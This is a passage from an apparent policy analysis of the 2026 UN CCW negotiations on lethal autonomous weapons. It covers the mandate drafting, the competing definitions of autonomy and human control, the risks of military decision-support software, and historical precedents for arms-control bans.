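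In the campaigners' defence, their side has since moved away from seeking a ban on one class of object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, with rules that apply to what a weapon does and how armed forces use it. This approach has won over many states. Rosert and Sauer were right that such support would not be enough in the CCW, but the later failure is only weak evidence for their explanation, because Russia and the United States would probably have resisted a binding text under any strategy.

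### Whether existing law is enough

The states that opposed a treaty usually gave a legal reason. In a working paper for the first session, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Its later paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, added that the technology could help limit civilian casualties. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still "not the right time" to begin negotiations on a binding instrument. According to the outlet, the United States feared that a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that complied.

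Russia took much the same position. On the first day of the 2026 conference, RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) quoted Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official. He said existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons, so Russia saw no need to revise or adapt it.

Nobody in Geneva disputes the first half of that statement, which is also the first guiding principle, but the second half does not follow from it. The general rule against unnecessary suffering already applied to blinding lasers in 1995, and states still wrote a specific ban. A general rule leaves each government to decide how the rule applies to its own weapons, and a protocol can settle some of those questions in advance.

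The objecting states could answer that someone must first show which question existing law leaves open. The United States made this point in 2026, when it wrote that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits. But it has been willing to write rules down. *Reaching Critical Will's Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes draft articles from the United States and nine other countries, with prohibitions based on existing humanitarian law. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether a text should bind states and whether it should go beyond the law they had already accepted.

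### What the talks achieved without a treaty

A more favourable view is that the talks built shared language and expertise that would be useful whenever states were ready for rules. The United States made this case in a later submission to the UN. It noted that delegations routinely included people with military, technical, legal and policy experience, and credited them with the eleven principles and several consensus reports. It also wrote that the group's newer mandate was clearly aimed at producing an instrument. Members adopted that mandate in November 2023, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). Under it, the experts were to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

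The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. The fullest account of the elements and the conference documents that followed is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements include a working description of the weapons and call on states to limit the types of target, duration and geographical area of an operation, and to make it possible, where feasible, to switch a weapon off. They also call for measures against biased data and people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much.

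This is more concrete than anything in the 2019 principles, which set no limits on time, place or type of target. Other parts had hardly changed. As in 2018, the experts agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The ICRC complained that they had only confirmed general principles and had not agreed on the content of any prohibition or restriction. The experts also dropped a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons from the final version, although it had broad support. Løvold called the September report heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

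The claim about shared language therefore seems right, but the consensus rule limits what that language can cover. States can develop detailed wording where they already agree, while the most contested points stay out of the text.

### The proposals before the 2026 conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, adds that the United Kingdom did not join them.

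A week later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that urged the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

Delegations could choose among three main proposals for the expert group's next mandate, which 日本時事新聞 compared:

- The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and ten days of meetings a year.
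- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a new protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft ready for that year's annual meeting.
- A third proposal, which appeared in the conference documents, also called for a new protocol, but with a draft due in 2028 and 15 days of meetings a year.

The conference opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The members never adopted an agenda or their rules of procedure, and they carried on without them.

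### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the drafting is Løvold's. He works at Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates said after closed meetings. He reports that the proposal for a protocol by 2028 had a clear majority behind it early in the week. The wording then changed as follows:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
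|---|---|
| Thursday evening, 19 November | Square brackets, which mark text without agreement, around all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
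| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Thursday's alternative to "negotiate" would have had the experts continue to consider and formulate, which Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes as their existing mandate. Members had also used "elaborate" before, in the mandate for 2022. The experts had elaborated "possible measures" in 2022 and formulated "elements" from 2024, but in 2026 the object of their work changed to an instrument.

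According to Løvold, nobody really knew what Friday's "framework protocol" was or how it would fit under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which is already a framework with protocols attached.

By the 2:00 draft, the majority had given up any commitment to a binding text. Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. The talks on a negotiating mandate collapsed just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), and the conference adopted the weaker text.

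Under that text, the experts are to develop an instrument by consensus, but its legal status is undecided. It should explain which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put them into practice. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will report to the members' annual meeting in 2028. Their report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The members thus postponed deciding whether the instrument would be binding, which had divided them all along. The deadline matches the proposal for a protocol by 2028, and the number of days matches the American proposal.

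### How many states wanted a binding text, and who stopped it

Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A news extract in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the number at nearly 100, and the Guardian reported more than 100. If all 98 states belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members.

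The 163 votes in the General Assembly committee measure something slightly different, because many states outside the CCW could vote there and a state can favour negotiations without having decided that the result should be binding.

Accounts of who stopped the treaty also differ. Løvold and the Guardian give Russia the central role on the final night. The extract in Ziegler lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States, Israel and some other countries considered the demands premature and excessive. The official final document identifies no objector.

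These accounts are compatible. The United States had argued in writing for a non-binding result, and Russia reportedly refused the last two phrases. But because Russia held out until the end, the United States never had to reveal whether it would have blocked the 2:00 draft alone. That draft left the instrument's legal force open, so Washington might have been able to accept it. Other states that disliked a treaty could also stay quiet, a problem Ebo and Prizeman warned about in consensus bodies generally.

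### How each side explained the result

Campaigners blamed the procedure and the major powers. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the consensus principle had led to "an empty agreement". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, but called the level of support for negotiations a strong signal.

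The objecting states had explained their positions before the conference ended. In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It repeated that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Vorontsov, speaking for Russia, said it was too early for new restrictions or prohibitions. He wanted the experts to build on what they had achieved, under a balanced mandate that took every member's position into account. In October another Russian official had rejected what Infox.ru's *Россия не поддержала запрет на автономное оружие с ИИ* (2026) called an "instant ban" sought by "radical" states.

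The American proposal was hardly a fast alternative to a treaty. The United States asked for five years to produce its own non-binding document, while the seven states wanted a draft protocol within one. The American concern about speed is still a serious one, because one year may have been too optimistic and ratification would have added to it, as a treaty can take years to enter into force. Russia mainly argued that the proposed ban was too sudden and too broad. This argument applies less well to the drafts of the final night, which no longer contained any immediate ban.

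Some officials were more positive. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. They have a point, since the experts now have to produce an instrument and recommend its legal form. But the experts must also adopt their report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, just as they could in 2026.

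The expert group's mandate ran only to 2026, so if the majority at the conference had refused to give way, the consensus rule might have left the group without a mandate for 2027. Russia said it wanted a new mandate too, which gave the majority some leverage. But the majority made nearly all the concessions, probably because it cared more about keeping the talks going.

### Leaving the forum

Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the Geneva talks. Human Rights Watch had said the same in 2021. The landmine and cluster-munition bans are encouraging precedents for anyone who mainly wants a treaty.

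The usual objection is that the main military powers stay out. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, but none has joined the landmine treaty. The Japanese government argued similarly in 2024 that rules can only be effective if all the relevant states take part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 described the concern that a treaty without North Korea, Russia, China and the United States would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons.

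Supporters of an outside treaty can answer that a CCW protocol also binds only the states that join it. Russia could in principle have let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then declined to join. Instead it blocked even negotiations, which suggests that it expected a treaty to cause it some trouble even if it stayed out, perhaps by making the weapons disreputable or putting pressure on its partners. Treaties can affect states that don't join them. The United States never joined the landmine ban but made almost no use of antipersonnel mines for decades afterwards, although in 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

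A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would also need enough members, and the 163 votes for the resolution do not guarantee them. The resolution called for negotiations among the CCW's members, and some governments may have supported it because the major powers would take part. France and Germany joined the October coalition on the same basis. Nobody knows how many of these states would follow Austria or Mexico into a process that the United States and Russia boycotted.

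The vote also matters for the test-case argument because it suggests that the consensus rule was not the only reason for the failure. The United States and Russia also voted against negotiations in the General Assembly committee, where neither had a veto. A different forum could have produced a treaty on autonomous weapons, but there is little reason to think that either country would have joined it. This is discouraging for advanced AI because an agreement would need the major powers.

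## Defining what is to be limited: autonomy, human control and decision support

Before a state agrees to limit a weapon, it needs to know which of its own and its rivals' weapons the limit covers. This is still unsettled for autonomous weapons. A ban with a broad definition would cover missile defences that navies have used for decades and put off every state that owns them, while a narrow definition could let states sign without giving up anything. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing on the talks, the expert group's Dutch chair said the controversial points included whether to cover existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must have, and how to tell lethal systems from non-lethal ones. Blanchard and Goussac still found states divided over definitions in September 2025.

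States and scholars have mostly tried to set limits according to what the machine can do, what a person does, or what the weapon attacks.

### What the machine can do

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC uses almost the same words. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes both and points out that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. Usually a person chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon then searches an area for them. If "selecting" includes choosing the category, these weapons do not select targets entirely by themselves, but if it means only the search, the definition leaves out much of what people contributed.

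The directive has a separate class for semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because this definition depends on intended use, two drones with identical software could belong to different classes if their owners planned to use them differently.

The UN expert group's draft of June 2026, which Sari also quotes, instead covers any combination of weapons and linked technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its human operator intervening. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the group adopted its report that September that the paragraph covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of their primary function or what their designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted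 them.

Single words in the definition of autonomous weapons have caused long arguments. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 restored the word "identify", which an earlier version had left out. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that some feared this would narrow the category, presumably because a weapon whose operator has described the targets in advance might not count as identifying them itself. The chair therefore added that a system still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets. A bill in the U.S. Congress is much broader because it uses "or" in "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, it covers a weapon system that identifies targets by itself and then waits for a person to fire.

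The expert group also made an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. The chair's example was a particular formation that military personnel have identified. The definition still covers a weapon that looks for any member of a class. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Ireland saw a loophole in this exception, because an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had picked each one.

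China proposed a far narrower definition in a 2018 position paper. It covers only weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started ("impossibility for termination"), have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the law already forbids indiscriminate ones, so a ban would restrict China and everyone else very little. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* similarly criticizes definitions that depend on a machine exceeding human expectations, because they exclude most of the systems that armed forces already have or will have soon.

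The US and UN definitions avoid that problem, but they group a ship's gun from 1980 with a future machine that searches a city for people to attack. They also leave out software that only gives advice.

### What the person does

Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that a person must keep real understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. Its advantage is that nobody has to define exactly what kind of machine is being used. It is hard to decide how much control is enough, and states gave very different answers in 2026. Bangladesh said that choosing a category of targets was not enough and that people should determine the specific targets. Turkey said that the group's text did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia called human control important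 but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods.

Some years earlier, Ford (2020), then an American assistant secretary of state, had criticised the phrase itself in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that control is a matter of degree. A fighter pilot makes the final decision to fire, but often cannot see the enemy and knows about it only through software that sorts and interprets the sensor data. Some warnings on the display would lead practically any pilot to shoot. Ford suggested that the judgement people exercise while developing and deploying a weapon may often matter more for its lawfulness than their control at any given moment.

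This is a good argument against treating the fact that a person pulled the trigger as proof of control. It seems weaker as a general replacement for that test, since even a careful engineer working three years ago could not have taken account of a particular soldier who is surrendering now.

Existing law requires anyone who plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so an operator who has chosen only a category of target cannot complete it before launch. On this reading, part of the verification has to happen while the weapon is searching, and people and machines have to share the work. Sari describes the ICRC as holding that operators must finish verifying before launch, which would make it hard to use any weapon that searches for targets its operator does not yet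 know about.

The expert group's December 2025 draft set out human control as a list of measures. Besides the limits on targets, time and area that remained in the final report, it would have states cap the number of attacks a system can make by itself and ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission through machine learning without a person's involvement. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the word "meaningful". Campaigners noticed the omission, and UNODA's (2026) meeting page lists a side event on, among other things, "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

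### What the weapon attacks

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed an additional limit based on the target, a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC supports the ban partly because it finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It is also concerned that police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them.

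For weapons that attack objects, the ICRC wanted to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying civilian passengers again by the afternoon, and a weapon that received its instructions in the morning could hit them. Earlier drafts included a similar restriction, but the July 2026 draft contained neither that restriction nor the ban on targeting people.

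A rule about targets is easier to explain than one about degrees of control, and it addresses the humanitarian campaigners' main fear. It does much less for the strategists who worry about inadvertent escalation. A warship is military by nature, so the rule would allow an autonomous attack on one, and that attack could start a war. The rule also protects fewer people than it might seem to, because an attack on a tank can kill its crew.

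### Five hard cases

The table applies each approach to the same five cases. It uses the demanding standard of real understanding and influence for the human role, and the ICRC's two proposals for the target.

| Case | What the machine can do | What the person does | What the weapon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Autonomous | Probably acceptable: a sailor turns it on against a known threat, but cannot approve each shot | Allowed, since missiles are military by nature |
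| Anti-radar loitering munition | Autonomous | Depends on how long and how widely it searches | Allowed against military radars |
| Landmine | Disputed: it reacts to a signal, which may not count as selecting | Unacceptable: whoever laid it cannot know who will set it off, or when | Prohibited if people trigger it; an anti-vehicle mine fails if a bus can set it off |
| Armed drone that finishes its attack after losing its link | Not autonomous if it can only pursue the target a person chose; autonomous if it can pick another | Acceptable for a few seconds, doubtful for longer, since nobody can call it off | Depends on whether the target is a person or a military object |
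| Software whose proposals a person approves in seconds | Not an autonomous weapon, since it does not fire | Unacceptable if the approval is a formality | Outside the rule, even if it proposes people |

The best-known missile defence is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have adopted. It searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit without crew input during the engagement. Ford pointed out that crews use the automatic mode only under serious threat at sea, and that hardly anyone seems unnerved by it. This is an argument for regulating where and when armed forces use a weapon, since the same gun on automatic beside a busy airport would raise very different concerns.

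The Israeli Harpy, from the late 1980s, flies around until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Its operator knows that the target will be a radar but may not know which one. Ireland's point about time and distance applies here, because a search of several hours over a large area leaves much more room for unexpected results than ten minutes over a known air-defence site.

Mines are hard to classify under definitions based on capability. Critics of the American wording say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, and Ford himself described mines that recognise the sound of a submarine or the clank of steel treads. The US directive avoids the problem by exempting mines. The expert group's wording probably excludes simple pressure mines because they do not identify anything, although they give people less control than any other weapon discussed here.

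Whether the drone counts as autonomous can depend on the words "intended" and "capable". If its software could find a new target, but its owner intends it only to finish the attack already under way, it would be semi-autonomous under the US directive. It might be autonomous under the expert group's text, depending on how broadly states read the text's exception for targets that people have chosen.

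None of the three approaches gives a sensible answer in all five cases, which is a reason to combine them. The expert group's draft does this to some extent. It defines the weapons it covers by their capability, then limits their effects and requires human control. The ICRC's ban would also apply only to weapons inside that definition. But anything outside the definition, including the software in the last row, is then exempt from the other rules as well.

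### Whether vague wording helped

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than twelve years without settling on a definition, and some thought this was an advantage. The United States told the expert group that working on a definition would be "counterproductive" because it would divert time from understanding the issues to negotiating what a rule would cover. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 are some evidence for this view, since states agreed on them without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

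By 2026, states that wanted binding rules were making a similar argument for the opposite purpose. Ireland called it futile to look for a watertight definition before negotiations began and doubted that one existed. Bangladesh said it was not seeking perfection and wanted to start negotiating. The December draft allowed for "potential modification" of its definition and for excluding certain types of system later.

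The opposing argument is that vague wording let every state keep its programme. In *Laying Down the LAWS*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sullivan argued that states could not properly weigh the risks until they agreed on what they were discussing. Sullivan considered Washington's preferred "general understanding" of the weapons' characteristics too vague for that and thought it would leave the United States freer to develop such weapons. Ford explained the difficulty differently, doubting that the category was "definable enough to be 'ban-able'".

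Turkey's statement on the last day of the 2026 session supports both sides. Turkey was ready to join the consensus, but it stated for the record that the text created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties each state already had, and that nothing in the report restricted research or industry. The loose wording kept Turkey in the agreement without requiring anything of it. A few days later, Austria warned about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

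Insisting on precision would probably not have produced a stronger text. When the drafts became more specific, some states removed the specific parts. In August 2026 the ICRC called requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability essential. The final version dropped all four, along with references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blamed Russia and the United States, among others. States that did not want limits could weaken a precise text as easily as accept a vague one, so the vagueness was probably more a result of their reluctance than a cause of it.

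### Software that only advises

Most of this argument concerned weapons that fire by themselves. In 2020 Persi Paoli and colleagues argued that decision-support systems were in a "digital grey zone" between autonomous weapons and military versions of civilian AI, such as logistics software. The weapons talks did not cover them because they are not weapons and a person always makes the decision. For the same reasons, armed forces rarely gave them the oversight and testing that weapons receive, and could introduce them faster. Public scrutiny and outside reviewers have improved some civilian AI, but military secrecy makes similar improvements unlikely for military decision-support systems.

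The study groups the risks by source, one of which is the technology itself. AI systems work best when success is easy to define, but "hostile action" is hard to define because the same behaviour can look threatening to one observer and helpful to another who knows the local customs. The software will favour one interpretation, and its user may not realise there was another. Training data can also be biased or out of date, and correcting one kind of bias may make another worse. Many systems are opaque even to their developers, and military secrecy then creates what the study calls a "double black box".

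People are another source of risk, because some accept a computer's output without questioning it (automation bias) and others reject it simply because a computer produced it. A person in the loop is therefore a safeguard only if that person knows when to trust the system.

The last source is the environment. An enemy will try to deceive the software, and subtle changes to an object can be enough. Researchers altered the surface of a plastic turtle so that an image classifier would label it as a rifle. Several systems may also interact in ways nobody planned, whether they belong to one armed force, to allies or to enemies.

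Persi Paoli and colleagues then asked whether the usual aims of arms control still made sense for software of this kind. They listed four:

- Stability means removing incentives to strike first and lowering the risk of accidental war or escalation.
- Safety means reducing the dangers of military operations themselves.
- Legality means keeping military practice compatible with international law.
- Efficacy means giving states and others enough incentive to carry out the controls.

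They concluded that all four still applied, but that AI blurred the line between safety and stability. Strategists have traditionally thought of escalation as something leaders choose and of accidents as a separate, technical problem. But if commanders rely on software they do not fully understand, a technical failure can itself become an escalation. Efficacy is also harder to achieve than it was for missiles, because companies and researchers, as well as states, need incentives.

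The study described a single treaty on military AI as unlikely in the foreseeable future, so it examined existing rules that states could extend. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. States could agree that decision-support systems count as "means or methods of warfare", which would make legal review of these systems compulsory.

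Legal reviews of new weapons are an attractive way to regulate autonomous weapons because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires them, and even opponents of a new treaty support them. Ford wrote that he knew of no persuasive evidence that such reviews were inherently unable to deal with autonomous weapons. But each state runs its own reviews, usually in secret, and some important states, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons anyway. Testing is also difficult. Developers of self-driving cars can learn from long trials on public roads, with a person ready to take over, but software that recommends targets in a war has no obvious equivalent. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggested that experienced states share their methods with others.

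A more basic problem is that the lawfulness of this software depends heavily on how people use it. A program that proposes targets might pass a review on the assumption that analysts will spend an hour on each proposal, but then go to a unit that spends twenty seconds. Reviewers could deal with this by treating the whole procedure, including the time for checking and the evidence the analyst sees, as the "method of warfare". The duty to verify targets applies whether or not a review has taken place, so a commander cannot satisfy it by pointing to the software's recommendation.

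The expert group has moved partly in this direction, but only for weapons. Under its December 2025 draft, states should conduct legal reviews and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. That rule would also be useful for decision-support software, which developers can update far more often than a gun. Blanchard and Goussac thought states might be missing an opportunity to connect the weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI. They recommended that states, when making decisions on autonomous weapons, consider the risks common to all uses of AI in decisions to use force.

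### A definition based on behaviour

In 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* proposed a single definition covering both weapons and advisory software. A system would require enhanced oversight if it met two criteria. First, it must depend on AI methods, such as neural networks, that risk misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, changing after deployment, or failing in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, AI must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

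For the five hard cases, the results are almost the reverse of those in the capability column. The Harpy falls outside the definition because its simple radar-seeking is predictable. A landmine or a missile defence that runs on fixed rules would also fall outside it. The definition would probably include a drone that uses a neural network to follow its target after losing its link. It would probably also include software that proposes targets, since the paper's examples include Lavender, an Israeli system, and the Pentagon's Project Maven.

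This proposal fits the dangers that Persi Paoli and colleagues described better than a test of who fires the weapon. It would also exclude the old defensive systems that make states nervous about broad definitions. But it would leave rule-based weapons to other rules, and a badly designed one does its victims as much harm as one containing a neural network. The first criterion also leaves room for dispute, since a government could say that it had tested its system thoroughly and that the listed risks no longer applied.

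How much this matters depends on which rules apply to the systems a definition covers. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the expert group's definition broad and to write both prohibitions and positive obligations within it. States can accept a broad definition more easily for a testing obligation than for a ban, because testing one system too many wastes some time and money, while scrapping one may remove a defence they rely on. The 2025 proposal calls for oversight, so its definition can be broad.

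Applying it between rival states would be harder. An inspector would have to examine the software to find out whether a weapon needed its AI component. Ford doubted that governments would hand over the source code of their most advanced weapons, and asked how anyone would know that a state had not changed the code right after the inspection.

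## When states give up a weapon: the conditions, applied to AI

To judge whether states would limit military AI, scholars looked to the history of older weapons. At first, each side mostly cited the cases that suited it. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons pointed to chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Sceptics pointed to aerial bombing and to the crossbow, which medieval popes banned with no lasting effect. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, complained that there was little analysis of which of these weapons autonomous ones most resemble. She and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, each tried to work out more systematically why some limits hold.

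### The lists drawn up by Watts and Crootof

Watts asked which features make a weapon tolerant of regulation or resistant to it. Scharre and Lamberth summarise his six criteria:

- **Effectiveness:** states rarely accept limits on a weapon that reaches otherwise safe targets or can win wars.
- **Novelty:** the record is mixed, since states accepted early limits on some new weapons and refused them on others.
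- **Deployment:** armed forces resist limits on weapons they already rely on.
- **Medical compatibility:** weapons are hard to ban if military hospitals can treat the wounds they cause.
- **Disruptiveness:** powerful states often try to restrict weapons that threaten their position, but they usually fail.
- **Notoriety:** public disapproval makes a limit more likely.

Crootof was interested only in bans. She called a ban successful if states adopted it and it actually limited use of the weapon, and she found eight factors that seemed to help:

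1. The weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
2. It is indiscriminate by nature.
3. It is not very effective.
4. Armed forces can do the same job by other means.
5. The ban is clear and narrow.
6. States have already regulated this weapon or a similar one.
7. The public and campaigners care about it.
8. Enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon.

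Crootof did not try to weigh these factors against each other. She doubted that the claim of unnecessary suffering helps much, since campaigners make it about nearly every weapon they want to ban.

In her view, only the strength of the campaign clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armed forces already had some of these weapons, which could react faster than people and do things that no other weapon could. She thought states were unlikely to agree on a ban unless it was so narrow that it defined the weapons out of existence. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a widely ratified treaty was unlikely in the immediate future, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be.

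Both forecasts have held for about a decade, but they were fairly safe because states compete in most military technologies without any agreed limits.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists to make a simpler model. They argue that arms control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible.

The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Military value matters more, and it is highest for weapons that give a decisive advantage or do something nothing else can. A weapon can seem horrible because of the wounds it causes, because it kills civilians indiscriminately, because it makes a crisis or an arms race more dangerous, or because it threatens the people in power. Each state would like to keep the weapon and deny it to its enemies, so it will accept a limit only if it fears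 their use of the weapon more than it values its own use.

Feasibility has four parts:

- **Clarity:** states know exactly what they may and may not do.
- **Ability to comply:** their forces can follow the rule under the pressure of war.
- **Ability to verify:** each state can tell whether the others are complying, through inspections, satellites or ordinary observation.
- **Number of states needed:** the fewer that have to agree, the better.

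Even a desirable and feasible limit usually depends on reciprocity, where each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate in kind if it doesn't. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later version of the same work, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

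Precedent also helps states give up a weapon. Old taboos against poison probably prepared the way for the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the landmine ban probably did the same for the ban on cluster munitions. All these conditions change over time, because a weapon can become more useful or more disreputable.

### The model applied to past weapons

The ban on blinding lasers has held mainly because states give up so little by accepting it. It covers only lasers meant to blind people permanently. Armed forces can still use lasers that dazzle temporarily, as American troops did at checkpoints in Iraq in 2006, and the protocol does not prohibit blinding that is a side effect of lawful use. The weapon seemed horrible because the injury was unfamiliar, although Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed.

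Human Rights Watch presented this ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the two cases differ in crucial ways. In her longer article, she argued that armed forces could do without blinding lasers because they had substitutes, and that the lasers' effects were fairly predictable. She thought neither was true of autonomous weapons.

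Poison gas is probably the most useful case, because armies used it heavily in the First World War but hardly at all on the battlefields of the Second. In April 1915, Germany released 170 tons of chlorine near Ypres to try to break the stalemate. It argued that this was legal because an 1899 declaration covered only gas in projectiles. Gas killed about 90,000 people during the war, less than 1% of all the dead, and did little to change the outcome.

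By the Second World War, the major powers had large stocks of gas, and they knew that using it would bring retaliation without much military benefit. They also had a simple rule to follow, "no gas". The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much, where and against whom. Governments could also keep the gas in central stores, so a junior officer was less likely to break the rule. Restraint was weakest where the victims could not retaliate with gas. Japan used some gas against China, which had none, and Syria's Bashar al-Assad later used it on his own people.

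Forces tend to abandon a rule they cannot follow without endangering themselves, as submarine warfare shows. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and provide for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for extra people. Germany mostly obeyed the rule at the start of the First World War. But Britain had begun to arm its merchant ships in 1913, and it told them to fire on or ram submarines. Germany gave up the rule entirely in 1917. States repeated the rule in treaties of 1930 and 1936, but in the Second World War German restraint eroded within weeks, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

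States tried two kinds of limit on landmines. In 1980 they agreed on rules for where armies could lay mines and how to mark them. Scharre and Lamberth call these rules a "miserable failure", and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A 1997 treaty banned antipersonnel mines altogether. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines.

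The cluster-munition convention of 2008 also appears to be a simple ban. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons, but the definition leaves out munitions that have fewer than ten submunitions and meet several other conditions. Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. The short rule helps to stigmatise the weapon, and the exceptions made agreement possible.

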